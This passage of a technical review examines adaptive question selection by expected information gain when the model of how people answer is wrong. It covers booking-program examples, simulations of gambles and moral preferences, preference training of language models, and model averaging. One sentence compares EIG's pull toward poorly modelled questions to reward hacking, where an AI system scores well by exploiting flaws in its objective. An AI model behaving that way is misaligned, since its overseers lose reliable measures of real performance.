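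The same unrepresentative questions did more damage when the model fitted worse. Sloman and colleagues had expected a worse model to do more harm by choosing worse questions, but that can't be the reason here. In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the EIG of a question depends on where the program has already asked but not on the answers it received, so the program could list all its questions in advance. The programs in each comparison therefore asked the same questions however curved the truth was.

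The bias vanished when the programs assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100. It shrank by nearly as much when the researchers kept the original questions and changed only the assumed noise. They suggest that assuming more noise lowers the divergence because the wider predictions overlap more with the real answers. In the most misspecified simulation, the divergence fell from 4.44 to 1.85.

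However, overstating the noise tenfold adds 1.81 to the divergence by itself, so nearly all of the remaining 1.85 comes from the wrong noise level. A simulation with only slight curvature must therefore have become more misspecified by this measure. The part due to the wrong shape fell in every simulation because the log-probability score divides each squared miss by 2σ². A miss of 300 adds 4.5 to the loss when σ is 100 but only 0.045 when σ is 1,000.

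A program can thus eliminate active learning bias on this score while its estimates remain just as wrong. In the delay example, a program that asks only at the ends will eventually settle on y = x, whatever noise it assumes. Wider predictions help someone who needs an accurate measure of uncertainty, but they don't help a booking program decide how much a half-hour delay matters.

### Missing the error and seeking it out

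The program in the delay example never detects that its model is wrong, because a straight line fits both ends perfectly. In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that a similar failure can occur with only two experiments. Under the assumed model, the average result of the first experiment is an unknown θ, and the average result of the second is zero whatever θ is. In reality, the second average isn't zero. A program that chooses each experiment to learn the most about θ always picks the first one, so it never gets the data that would show the model is wrong.

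A booking program can have the same blind spot. Suppose its model includes only price and duration, and the customer hates night trains. A choice between a day train and a night train with the same price and duration would reveal this. But the model assigns the two trains equal utility for every possible customer, so the program predicts a fifty-fifty answer and computes an EIG of zero. Random questioning would include such choices as often as they occur in the target distribution. The program would still treat the answers as noise, but someone checking its predictions could notice the pattern.

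Adaptive questioning can also do the opposite and concentrate on questions where the model is badly wrong. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026), in *DiffBED*, argue that maximising EIG tends to do this when there are very many possible questions. They split the EIG into three parts:

EIG(x) = true EIG(x) + overconfidence(x) + [H_model(y | x) − H_true(y | x)]

The true EIG is the EIG calculated with a correct response model. Overconfidence is the real entropy of a person's answer minus its entropy under the assumed model, averaged over possible preferences. The last term is the difference in entropy between the two models' overall forecasts of the answer.

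The two train questions from the previous section illustrate the split, with an assumed β of 10 and a true β of 1. Question N, the near-tie, has an EIG of 0.94 bits, of which 0.04 are true information and 0.90 are overconfidence. Question F, with the options far apart, has an EIG of 0.31 bits, which is 0.21 bits of true information plus 0.14 bits of overconfidence, minus 0.04 bits for the difference in forecasts. The program picks N because it overestimates the customer's consistency most on that question.

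The difference in forecasts offers little protection, according to Saravanan and colleagues. A program that doesn't yet know the person's preferences will usually give an uncertain forecast whether or not its model is right. For question N, both forecasts are fifty-fifty, so the difference is zero.

The problem gets worse when the response model is a trained neural network, because it is reliable only on data similar to its training data. A search for the highest EIG leads away from familiar questions, so the model has to extrapolate. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a witness who saw four images at a time and ranked the two that looked most like a suspect. Directly maximising EIG produced images of meaningless pixel noise, which the model predicted with high confidence that the witness could rank. After 50 rounds, the program's estimates still barely resembled the true face, and its posterior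 had collapsed around a wrong one.

They also simulated a search for hidden signal sources, in which the assumed model was accurate only inside eight circular areas. The program that maximised EIG often took readings outside these areas and ended with larger errors than random guesses drawn from around them. A program that took the highest-EIG reading from 1,000 candidates located the sources less accurately than one that chose from only five, partly because a larger pool contains more unusual candidates. Saravanan and colleagues compare these results to *reward hacking*, where an AI system scores well on its objective by exploiting flaws in it.

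Random questioning doesn't use the response model to score questions, so it neither avoids nor seeks out the ones where that model is wrong.

### When better evidence makes things worse

Ordinarily, a better experiment doesn't lead to worse decisions on average, an idea the statistician David Blackwell made precise in the early 1950s. Experiment A is at least as informative as experiment B if someone could reproduce B's results by adding noise to A's, without knowing the truth. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) explains that this processing is known as *garbling*. Blackwell proved that someone who updates correctly and then takes the best available action will do at least as well on average with A as with B, whatever their prior and whatever is at stake. This property is called *Blackwell monotonicity*.

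When the response model is wrong, noisier answers can leave the program closer to the truth. Suppose the program asks question N and assumes β = 10, when the true β is 1. A fault in the booking website reverses a quarter of the customer's answers at random, and the program knows about the fault and allows for it. The fault lowers the chance that the answer points to the customer's true type from 62% to 56%. A program with the correct β would learn less as a result, with its average gain falling from 0.04 to 0.01 bits. But the realised gain of the program with the wrong β rises from −1.73 to −0.11 bits, because allowing for the fault makes it draw weaker conclusions from each answer. Reversing half of the answers would raise its gain to zero, because it would then draw no conclusions from them.

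Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that the standard way of comparing experiments fails when the model or the method of inference is wrong. The experiments it ranks as most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident, incorrect conclusions.

Iqbal and Rainforth explain that the guarantee fails because Blackwell's theorem assumes someone chooses the best action for each correct posterior, which a misspecified program doesn't do. When the program's output is a belief scored by its log-probability, the expected loss is the entropy of the correct posterior plus the average divergence between that posterior and the program's. Better evidence lowers the entropy but can increase the divergence by more.

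They also give an exact condition for problems with a finite number of possible truths. For any fixed rule that turns the correct posterior into an action, more information never hurts on average if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that posterior. Evidence replaces a vague belief with one of several possible sharper ones, which average out to thevague belief. Concavity means that the average loss at the sharper beliefs is no higher than the loss at the vague one. A rule that handles some sharp beliefs badly can violate this condition.

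According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), when there are more than two possible truths, only two continuous updating rules keep the guarantee for every decision. One is Bayes' law, and the other is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence.

Callahan and Catanach therefore replace the usual axioms for measuring an experiment's value with more general ones that allow for misspecification. They prove that *expected generalised information gain*, which violates the usual axioms, satisfies the new ones. This measure penalises errors of inference, and they also derive a second measure that penalises errors in the model.

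### Expected generalised information gain

*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) introduced expected generalised information gain, or EGIG. It has the same formula as the realised information gain from the previous section, but averages over people's real preferences instead of the program's prior. If that prior is correct, the two measures are equal.

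Calculating EGIG requires the true model, including how people answer and how common each set of preferences is. A designer who knew all that would already have given it to the program. As practical substitutes, Catanach and Das suggest either listing plausible models and looking for an experiment that does well across them, or calculating how quickly EGIG changes as the true model differs more from the assumed one.

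For the train questions, a designer might consider true β values of 1 and 10 equally plausible. If the program assumes β = 10, question N has an EGIG of −1.73 bits when the true β is 1 and 0.94 bits when it is 10, an average of about −0.4. Question F averages about −0.2. F is therefore the better choice, but on average the program would do better to ask neither question than to interpret either answer with β = 10. This average covers only the models the designer lists, so it won't account for lapses or night trains if nobody thinks of them.

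Catanach and Das also propose a measure, expected discriminatory information, which scores an experiment by how well it could distinguish the assumed model from an alternative. This measure would favour the night-train question that EIG scores at zero, if the alternative model includes an aversion to night trains.

### When adaptive questioning stays ahead

When the model is correct, adaptive questioning still gets equally close to the truth with fewer answers, as it did in the simulations by Sloman and colleagues. When the model is slightly wrong, adaptive questioning can remain more accurate for a long time. Suppose the true annoyance in the delay example is (1 − δ)x + δx², where δ sets how curved it is. Both long-run errors are then δ² times as large as before, and random questioning becomes more accurate after about 24σ²/δ² answers. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 2,400 answers, compared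 with 24 for the full parabola.

*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) shows that, for linear regression, the usual optimal design remains justified if the model error is small compared with 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. An error that is negligible in a short questionnaire can therefore be serious in a long one.

Sugiyama tested this by fitting a quadratic to a curve with an added cubic term of size δ, using 100 noisy observations in each of 100 runs. The table gives the average squared prediction error in thousandths.

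| Size of the cubic term | Optimal design | Random sampling from the target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct model) | 1.34 | 2.60 |
| 0.04 | 3.27 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 303 | 6.87 |

With a correct model, the optimal design halved the error. With δ = 0.04, the true curve looked almost quadratic, but the optimal design had already lost its advantage, though its error varied a lot between runs. With δ = 0.5, its error was 44 times that of random sampling. A wrong model could therefore increase the error far more than a correct model could reduce it.

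The results were less extreme on eight benchmark data sets, where Sugiyama chose 1,000 training points from 8,192. The optimal design beat random sampling on three and was comparable or worse on the other five. Sugiyama conjectures that the model was almost correct for those first three.

The relevant count is how many answers are used to estimate the same parameters. A program that asks one customer 20 questions may stop well before its model's flaws outweigh the advantage of well-chosen questions, but one that pools thousands of answers to estimate a single shared set of preferences is much more likely to pass that point.

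## Do adaptive questions still beat random ones when the model of the person is wrong?

Two sets of simulations have compared adaptive with random questions about choices between two options, while deliberately giving the program a wrong model of how people choose. Adaptive questions still did better with some errors in the model, but with others they lost their advantage, and in a few cases they did worse than random ones. Experiments on training language models did not vary how wrong the response model was, so they don't show how such errors affect the comparison.

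### Wrong models when the program only watches

Earlier research on wrong models of people mostly dealt with programs that watch someone act, not programs that choose what to ask. In *Human irrationality*, one simulated person planned only a few steps ahead, so they headed for a nearby reward because the other was beyond their horizon. The robot assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational and concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be worth much less than the distant one. A robot that allowed for short-sightedness learned much more, even if it assumed the wrong kind, such as a steep discount on later rewards instead of a hard limit on planning.

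Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the model of a person can distort the inferred reward. In their worst case, with continuous actions, a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model can still produce data that lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This requires the person to differ from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

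They also prove a more hopeful result, which assumes that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least some fixed amount for both the real person and the model. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. In simulations, and with data from ten people playing a moon-landing game, the error in the reward shrank steadily as the model came closer to real behaviour.

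That bound averages the model's error over situations people get into on their own, not over questions a program chooses. Neither paper tested adaptive questioning.

### Accepting or refusing a gamble

Sloman and colleagues did test it, in the simulated choices between gambles mentioned earlier. A simulated person could accept a gamble, winning G with probability p and otherwise losing L, or refuse it and keep what they had. The researchers generated 200 gambles at random and gave each the same weight in the target distribution. The program asked 100 questions in each run, and the researchers did 1,000 runs for each condition. They scored the program by the negative log-probability it gave to the person's responses to all 200 gambles.

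The program assumed *expected utility theory*, the classical account of rational choice under risk. It says that people value a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Sloman and colleagues used a deliberately simple version with one unknown, α:

V = p · G^α − (1 − p) · L^α

Here L is the size of the loss, and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, winning $20 is worth twice as much as winning $10, and at α = 0.5, only 1.4 times as much. The person accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βV)), which is Boltzmann choice with V as the utility difference. The person and the program both used β = 1, so the program assumed the correct noise level.

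When the simulated person also followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions both came close to the lowest achievable loss, but adaptive questions did so faster.

The researchers then made the person follow *cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 and which describes real decisions about gambles better. It adds two features. People feel losses more strongly than gains, so a factor Λ multiplies the loss. They also distort probabilities, through a function w:

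V = w(p) · G^α − w(1 − p) · Λ · L^α, where w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.5, for example, a 10% chance counts as 22% and a 90% chance as 72%. The researchers drew α and γ between 0 and 1 and Λ between 1 and 2, and made sure that no value of α in the program's model could reproduce the person's choices. Adaptive questioning now consistently ended with a higher loss than random questioning.

We can see what goes wrong by comparing how often a person with α = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and Λ = 2 accepts a few gambles with how often expected utility theory predicts they would for two values of α.

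| Gamble | Person accepts | Prediction with α = 0 | Prediction with α = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance to win $20, otherwise lose $10 | 31% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% chance to win $20, otherwise lose $10 | 86% | 69% | 86% |
| 50% chance to win $10, otherwise lose $10 | 20% | 50% | 50% |

For the first gamble, expected utility theory can't predict an acceptance rate below 50%, because the possible gain is larger than the loss and equally likely. The best-fitting α is 0 for this gamble and about 0.27 for the second, so the estimate depends on the mix of gambles the program presents.

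The third gamble would expose the error most clearly. The person refuses it four times out of five because they hate losing, but under expected utility theory the gain and the loss cancel out whatever α is. The program therefore predicts a 50% chance of refusal for every α, computes an EIG of zero, and prefers any question with a positive EIG. The booking program never asked about night trains for the same reason.

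As in the straight-line simulations, adaptive questioning did more damage when the model was further from the truth, though the relationship was looser. Sloman and colleagues also had the program assume more noise than there was, with β = 0.1 instead of 1. They report that this reduced the extra error from adaptive questioning, and a remark in their appendix implies that the extra error disappeared.

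But, as with the train delays, assuming more noise doesn't make the estimate right. With β = 0.1, the program can only get near the 86% in the second row by raising α to its upper limit of 1, which predicts 85%. It would then conclude that an extra dollar is worth just as much to the person however many they have already won, when their real α is 0.5.

The appendix has another test with yes-or-no answers. The log-odds of a yes followed a curve, while the program assumed a straight line. Adaptive questioning did worse than random questioning at all three levels of assumed noise, though the difference was smaller when the program assumed more noise.

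These simulations use 100 answers to estimate a single number, which is plenty for a lasting error to show. They also fix β, whereas many models of this kind estimate it. Sloman and colleagues suggest testing that case next.

### Simulated moral preferences

Sloman and colleagues changed the utility formula in one particular way. Keswani and colleagues covered many more kinds of error in their 2024 simulations of moral preferences. The simulations were meant for questions like the kidney comparisons described earlier, where the program must learn how much weight someone gives to each feature of a patient. Each simulated agent had 3 to 15 features to consider and answered up to 50 comparisons.

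The researchers compared random questioning with the near-tie method and the Bayesian method, which maximises EIG. At each step, both adaptive methods chose from 1,000 randomly generated comparisons. For each setting, the researchers simulated 50 agents and measured how often the learned weights predicted the agent's choice in 1,000 new comparisons.

All three methods passed their answers to the same procedure, which fitted one weight to each feature, so differences in accuracy came from the choice of questions. When the agents added up weighted features, with stable weights and no noise, both adaptive methods beat random questioning every time.

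Some agents followed a decision tree, a series of if-then rules, instead of weighting the features. Such an agent might favour patients over 50 but treat a 55-year-old and a 65-year-old the same. With many features, the Bayesian method was marginally more accurate than random questioning after 30 comparisons. With few features, both adaptive methods were about as accurate as random questioning, or less accurate.

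**Interactions.** Other agents gave a feature more or less weight depending on another feature, such as caring more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young. Every method lost accuracy as the number of interactions grew. Both adaptive methods could still beat random questioning after 30 comparisons if there were far fewer interactions than features.

Agents could also use features that the program didn't include. As the number of missing features grew, every method became less accurate and the adaptive methods' lead shrank.

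Missing features may do less harm in a simulation than in real life. If a hidden feature varies independently of the visible ones, its effect on the answers looks like extra noise, which doesn't favour any particular wrong conclusion. In real choices, features tend to be correlated. For example, night trains are often cheap, so a customer who dislikes travelling at night will turn down cheap trains, and a booking program that doesn't record which trains run at night will underestimate how much that customer cares about price.

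In another set of simulations, the agents changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some kept only the feature that had mattered most to them, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, the adaptive methods always outperformed random questioning.

How the adaptive methods did after the change depended on its size, its timing and the number of features. With 5 features, when agents narrowed their attention to one feature after 10 comparisons, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questioning again within another 10 comparisons on average. After a switch to entirely new weights, it was ahead within another 20. With 10 features, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questioning or worse after such a switch. The same was true when agents narrowed their attention to one feature after 20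 or 30 comparisons, and the adaptive methods didn't recover by the end of the questionnaire. Milder changes, in which agents kept their top four features, left the adaptive methods ahead in every setting.

When a person changes their mind, their earlier answers bias every method here, because the fitting procedure pools them with the new ones. The adaptive methods also use the earlier answers to choose new questions, so they keep selecting questions that would have been informative about the person's previous preferences. Random questions are no less useful after the change than before it.

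Keswani and colleagues modelled noise in two ways. In the first, the agent works out the utility difference correctly, but a random error is then added to it, so mistakes are most common on close calls. The Bayesian method kept its lead even when this noise was high, while the near-tie method didn't. At one fairly high noise level, the Bayesian method was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons.

This was a weak test of a wrong model, though. The random errors were Gaussian, and so is the noise in the formula that the Bayesian method uses to score questions, although the method may have had the amount of noise wrong.

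**Noise in the weights.** In the second version, the agent draws slightly different weights for every question, as though its priorities shifted from moment to moment. Both adaptive methods did about as well as random questioning at almost every noise level, and beat it only when the weights barely varied.

The choice of question affects the error rate differently under the two kinds of noise. Suppose the program doubles every difference between two patients. With noise in the answer, the utility difference doubles and the random error stays the same size, so the agent makes fewer mistakes. With noise in the weights, the random error doubles too, so the agent makes just as many mistakes. If the noise is in the weights but the program assumes it is in the answer, it will overestimate how reliable the answers to lopsided questions are.

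Keswani and colleagues also tried noise that faded as the agent answered more questions, as might happen when someone gets used to a difficult topic. The adaptive methods then did much better compared with random questioning when the noise was in the answer. When the noise was in the weights, they still did better only if it was small.

These agents were all simulated, and the researchers note that real moral preferences can be more complicated than weighted sums or shallow trees. They call for studies in which people answer both adaptively chosen and random comparisons.

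### Language models

Training a language model on preferences can take many thousands of comparisons, so choosing them well could save a lot of money. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. This method also relies on Boltzmann choice, treating the judge's preferences as noisy choices in which an answer's utility depends on how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began. Oh and colleagues studied the online version, in which the model keeps writing new answers to compare as it learns.

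Their active method first picked the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain. Among the answers to those prompts, it then chose the pairs with the largest difference in utility under the current model. EIG, by contrast, would tend to give such pairs a low score, because a large difference means the model already assigns one answer a high probability of winning.

The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions. Other AI models chose the preferred answers during training and later compared each trained model with the version it started from. A trained model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it won.

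Active selection showed no consistent benefit over random selection. Oh and colleagues trained models three times with each method for each of 27 combinations of judge, model and task, and random selection had the higher average win rate in 17. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively chosen ones. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

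Active selection may help preserve a model's general abilities. When a small Gemma model was trained to be harmless, random selection sometimes ruined those abilities. The model's average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and by 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. But the results varied enormously between runs, and the pattern was reversed elsewhere. On instruction following with a weak judge, a Llama model lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

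Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection does well because modern language models have already learned so much before this stage of training that they need little adjustment, and because their answers are varied and relevant enough that almost any pair is useful. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it doesn't involve a wrong response model. They also tested only one active method and used no human judges. The result is a good reason to include random selection in any comparison, but it doesn't show how EIG performs when people answer differently from what the program's model predicts.

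Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, got the opposite result with a different method. Their program wants to know which of two answers people prefer in every pair, and it keeps a confidence interval for each utility difference. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the program already knows which answer people prefer, however wide the interval is. The program therefore scores each pair by

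remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated utility difference

and asks about the pair with the highest score. This favours close calls, but only those where the program is still unsure.

The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are d separate preferences to learn, and one of them is a close call with a utility difference of ε. A method that spreads its questions almost evenly needs roughly d/ε² answers, because it asks about every preference as often as the hardest one requires. Zhao and Jun's method needs roughly d + 1/ε². With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

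They tested the method on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. They used a frozen language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers and trained only a linear reward model on those numbers. Over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. According to two AI judges, their method picked better answers on average than the other five methods, although some confidence intervals included zero.

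The near-tie method, one of the four, started slowly on the chatbot data but eventually did about as well as Zhao and Jun's method. In a simulation with 60 easy comparisons and 40 close calls, it did much worse than every other method, including random selection. It kept selecting the close calls, which were all similar to each other, and so gathered little information about most of the easy comparisons. The response model was correct in that simulation, so a poor rule for choosing questions can by itself make adaptive selection do worse than random selection.

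Zhao and Jun's guarantees assume that people follow the response model exactly for some setting of its parameters. The people who compared the chatbot answers surely didn't, so the gains on those data suggest that active selection can still help when the model is somewhat wrong. But nobody knows how large the error was, and the experiment didn't vary it.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different setups. Oh and colleagues trained the language model itself on a changing supply of answers and chose pairs with a large utility difference. Zhao and Jun trained a small reward model on a fixed collection and chose closely matched pairs where the preference was uncertain.

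### Adaptive surveys with real people

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey method that starts from a model of preferences and picks each participant's next question by an information criterion. The economists used it to measure how people feel about risk and about waiting for money. In simulations, they found that its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. They also surveyed 2,000 people representative of the US population, with real money at stake, and report that the method was faster and its estimates more accurate and more stable over time.

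This shows that adaptive questions can work well outside a simulation. But the comparison was with established survey methods, not with random questions interpreted by the same model, so some of the gain could come from the model and the Bayesian updating rather than the choice of questions.

Stability over time is also weaker evidence than it seems when the model might be wrong. If a program gives the same loss-averse person similar gambles on two occasions and interprets both sets of answers with expected utility theory, it will probably arrive at a similar wrong α each time. A better test would be to predict the person's choices on gambles the program didn't select, because a wrong α would lead to wrong predictions.

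### Which errors erase the lead and which reverse it

The table covers only the two sets of simulations that changed how people answer.

| How the simulated person differs from the model | Adaptive compared with random questioning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hates losses and distorts probabilities | Worse | Sloman and colleagues |
| Uses if-then rules, many features | Marginally better with EIG | Keswani and colleagues |
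| Uses if-then rules, few features | Similar or worse | Keswani and colleagues |
| Has a few interactions between features | Better | Keswani and colleagues |
| Uses many features the program can't see | Similar | Keswani and colleagues |
| Changes their mind slightly | Better | Keswani and colleagues |
| Changes their mind drastically, 10 features | Similar or worse | Keswani and colleagues |
| Makes random errors, mostly on close calls | Better with EIG | Keswani and colleagues |
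| Has weights that vary from question to question | Similar, unless they vary very little | Keswani and colleagues |

EIG still beat random questions when the noise in people's answers was roughly as assumed, or when the model was only slightly wrong. Larger errors in the model of moral preferences mostly erased this advantage. They limited how accurate any set of weights could be, so choosing better questions helped less.

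Adaptive questions did clearly worse than random ones in the gamble simulations, and sometimes after a drastic change of mind. In both cases, the program chose its next question based on a mistaken belief. After a change of mind, more answers should eventually solve the problem, because the new ones come to outnumber the old. With the gambles, more answers didn't help, because the mistake was in the formula.

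The two sets of simulations also differed in ways that make a reversal easier to see with the gambles. Sloman and colleagues used 100 answers to estimate one number, whereas Keswani and colleagues used at most 50 to estimate up to 15 weights, which may have been too few for a lasting bias to show. Keswani and colleagues mainly measured how often the program predicted the right choice, so a program that gave that choice a probability of 51% scored as well as one that gave it 99%. They also measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones, with similar results. Sloman and colleagues used log-probabilities, which penalise a wrong prediction more when the program is more confident in it.

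## Does averaging over several response models protect the choice of questions?

A booking program that doesn't know how noisy its customers' answers are can give probabilities to several response models and choose questions using their weighted average, instead of committing to one value of β. This limits the harm from a wrong model if the program gives enough weight to one that is nearly right. Averaging doesn't always lead to a better question, and it offers less protection if every candidate model is wrong.

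### Averaging the predictions

The program starts by giving each candidate model k a prior weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1. The candidates may be different formulas, or one formula with different values of β and the lapse rate. For each possible set of preferences, the program averages the candidates' predictions:

p̄(y | θ, x) = Σ w_k · p_k(y | θ, x)

The program then computes the EIG from p̄ in the usual way. β is now a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown that affects the answers but isn't what the program is meant to estimate. Because the same β affects all of one customer's answers, the program updates the probability of every combination of preferences and model after each answer.

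Suppose the program assigns equal probability to β = 1 and β = 10, and must choose between question N, where the options are nearly tied, and question F, where they are far apart. In question N, a hurried customer picks the faster train 62% of the time if β is 1 and 99.3% of the time if it is 10, which averages to 81%. The average for a thrifty customer is 19%. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.71 bits once the customer's type is known, so the EIG is 0.29 bits. In question F, the averages are 98% for the hurried customer and 50% for the thrifty one, and the EIG is 0.25 bits. The program therefore still asks N, which is the wrong question if β is actually 1.

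The table shows how the scores change with the weight on β = 1. The scores in the last two columns include information about β as well as about the preferences.

| Weight on β = 1 | N, preferences only | F, preferences only | N, preferences and β | F, preferences and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 3/4 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
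| 1 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

A program that scores questions by what they reveal about preferences switches to F only once the weight on β = 1 passes about 57%. At any lower weight, even 50%, it asks the same question as a program that assumes β is 10.

Averaging helps more with interpreting the answer than with choosing the question. If the true β is 1, the program with equal weights has a realised gain of −0.09 bits from question N, compared with −1.73 bits for the program that assumes β = 10. If the true β is 10, averaging reduces the gain from N to 0.68 bits, from a possible 0.94.

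### Learning about the person or about the noise

The total information in an answer splits into two parts:

information about θ and β = information about θ + information about β once θ is known

With three quarters of the weight on β = 1, question N gives 0.27 bits of information in total, but only 0.14 bits are about the customer's preferences and the rest are about the noise level. A program that maximises total information would ask N, while one that maximises only information about preferences would ask F.

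In an extreme case, one train is slightly better for both types of customer, with a utility gap of 0.3. The answer then gives no information about whether the customer is hurried. But a customer with β = 10 picks the better train 95% of the time and one with β = 1 only 57% of the time, so with equal weights on the two values of β, the answer gives 0.16 bits of information about β.

Knowing β would make later answers easier to interpret, so such a question could still be worth asking. In this example it isn't, at least in a two-question survey, because asking it first raises the expected gain from the best next question from 0.29 to only 0.36 bits, while asking N twice gives 0.42 bits in total. In a longer survey, the program could use what it learned about β to interpret many later answers. A greedy program doesn't account for this benefit, because it considers only the gain from the next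 question.

In *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning Under Prior Misspecification*, Sloman, Bharti and Kaski (2023) study a similar choice between information that will transfer to other settings and information specific to the current one. If the prior is wrong, a program can collect information that seems transferable but isn't. They propose a diagnostic for this risk, and advise seeking setting-specific information when the risk is present and transferable information otherwise. They have demonstrated the idea only with synthetic participants.

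### How much protection a given weight buys

Suppose one of the candidate models is exactly right and starts with weight w. The averaged model then gives any series of answers at least w times the probability that the right model gives it. On average, the program's total realised gain is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits below what it would have gained from the same questions using the right model alone. However long the questionnaire, this limit is 1 bit for a weight of one half and 6.6 bits for a weight of 1%. A program that relies on a single wrong model has no such limit on its shortfall.

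Giving even a small weight to a model that allows lapses can greatly reduce how strongly one answer counts as evidence. Earlier, a slow-train answer to question F favoured thrifty by 5 trillion to 1 because the program ruled out lapses. If the program gives a 1% weight to a model in which customers tap at random one time in ten, the same answer favours thrifty by only 1,000 to 1. With a weight of one half, the figure is 20 to 1, not far from the 10 to 1 that the lapse model gives on its own.

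This limit applies to how the program interprets the answers, and doesn't guarantee that it asks good questions. It also holds only if the right response model is on the list.

Suppose customers have β = 10 and lapse one time in ten, but the program averages over only two plain Boltzmann models, with β = 1 and β = 10. The questions it asks determine which model the answers favour. Each answer to N favours β = 10 by 0.31 bits on average, because customers rarely go wrong on it. Each answer to F from a hurried customer favours β = 1 by about 1.9 bits on average, because β = 10 makes the occasional slow-train answer almost impossible. After 200 answers to N from customers whose types it already knew, the program would be almost certain that β is 10. It would then treat a new customer's lapse on F as evidence of 5 trillion to 1 for the wrong type, just as it would if it used β = 10 alone.

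### Six models of waiting for money

It can be hard to get the right model on the list, as research on *temporal discounting* shows. Temporal discounting is people's tendency to value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. In the most widely used model, hyperbolic discounting, an amount A after a delay D is worth A / (1 + kD), where k measures the person's impatience. Psychologists and economists have proposed many alternatives but haven't agreed on one.

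Cavagnaro's *On the functional form of temporal discounting* describes an adaptive experiment designed to compare six popular models. The program picked the choices whose answers would best distinguish the models. Each model was inadequate in some way to describe the full range of behaviour across participants.

That is a reason to average, because a program that used any one of the six models for everybody would misjudge some people. It is also a reason for caution, because averaging would work only for people whom at least one of the six describes well. For anyone else, the weights will settle on whichever model comes closest on the questions asked.

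Estimates of impatience seem to depend on the questions. Konstantinidis (2023) reports generally low correlations between the parameters estimated for the same person from different sets of choices. If a model were right and each set of choices pinned down its parameters well, the estimates would agree. A wrong model is only one possible cause, because some models and sets of choices in the same study also recovered parameters poorly.

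One way to avoid listing formulas is to fit the shape of the curve to the data. Lee, Glaze and colleagues model utility with cubic Bezier splines, smooth curves that only have to keep rising or keep falling, so they can fit choices that fixed formulas can't. However, their parameters are less directly connected to traits. The hyperbolic model describes a person's impatience with a single number, k, while a free-form curve has to be summarised to give a measure of impatience.

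### Choosing with one model and updating with another

Sometimes a designer has a realistic model of how people answer but can't use it to update beliefs, perhaps because the calculation is too hard or because they want the final estimates in simpler terms. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, suggest using two models. The *designer model* generates the answers that might occur, and the *fitted model* interprets them. To score a question, the program

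1. draws a set of preferences and an answer from the designer model,
2. updates on that answer with the fitted model,
3. measures how far the resulting estimate is from the preferences it drew, and
4. repeats this many times and averages the results.

The method needs only simulated answers from the designer model, which can therefore include lapses, drifting preferences or anything else a designer can program.

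The earlier example of expected generalised information gain worked this way, with β = 10 in the fitted model and an even mix of β = 1 and β = 10 in the designer model. N scored −0.4 bits and F −0.2, so the program would ask F. If it also used the average to interpret the answers, N would score 0.29 bits and F 0.25. Switching from N to F raises the score by 0.2 bits, while changing the interpretation raises it by more than twice as much. Overstall and McGree prove more generally that if both models have the same parameters, updating with the fitted model can never do better on average than updating with the designer model.

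The measure used in step 3 matters. A program could instead record its remaining uncertainty after updating, which gives the same ranking in ordinary EIG calculations but not when there are two models. After either answer to question N, a program that assumes β = 10 assigns 99.3% probability to one customer type, so its uncertainty falls by 0.94 bits even if every simulated answer is a coin flip. Overstall and McGree show that a score of this kind rewards only precision, while one that compares the estimate with the true value also penalises bias.

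They tried the method on an experiment with 16 runs and three adjustable settings. The fitted model was a regression with ten coefficients, and the designer model let every combination of settings have its own average result. The usual optimal design used 16 different combinations, while theirs used ten, the minimum for estimating the regression, and made the other six runs repeats. Repeats show how much results vary when the settings stay the same, without relying on the regression.

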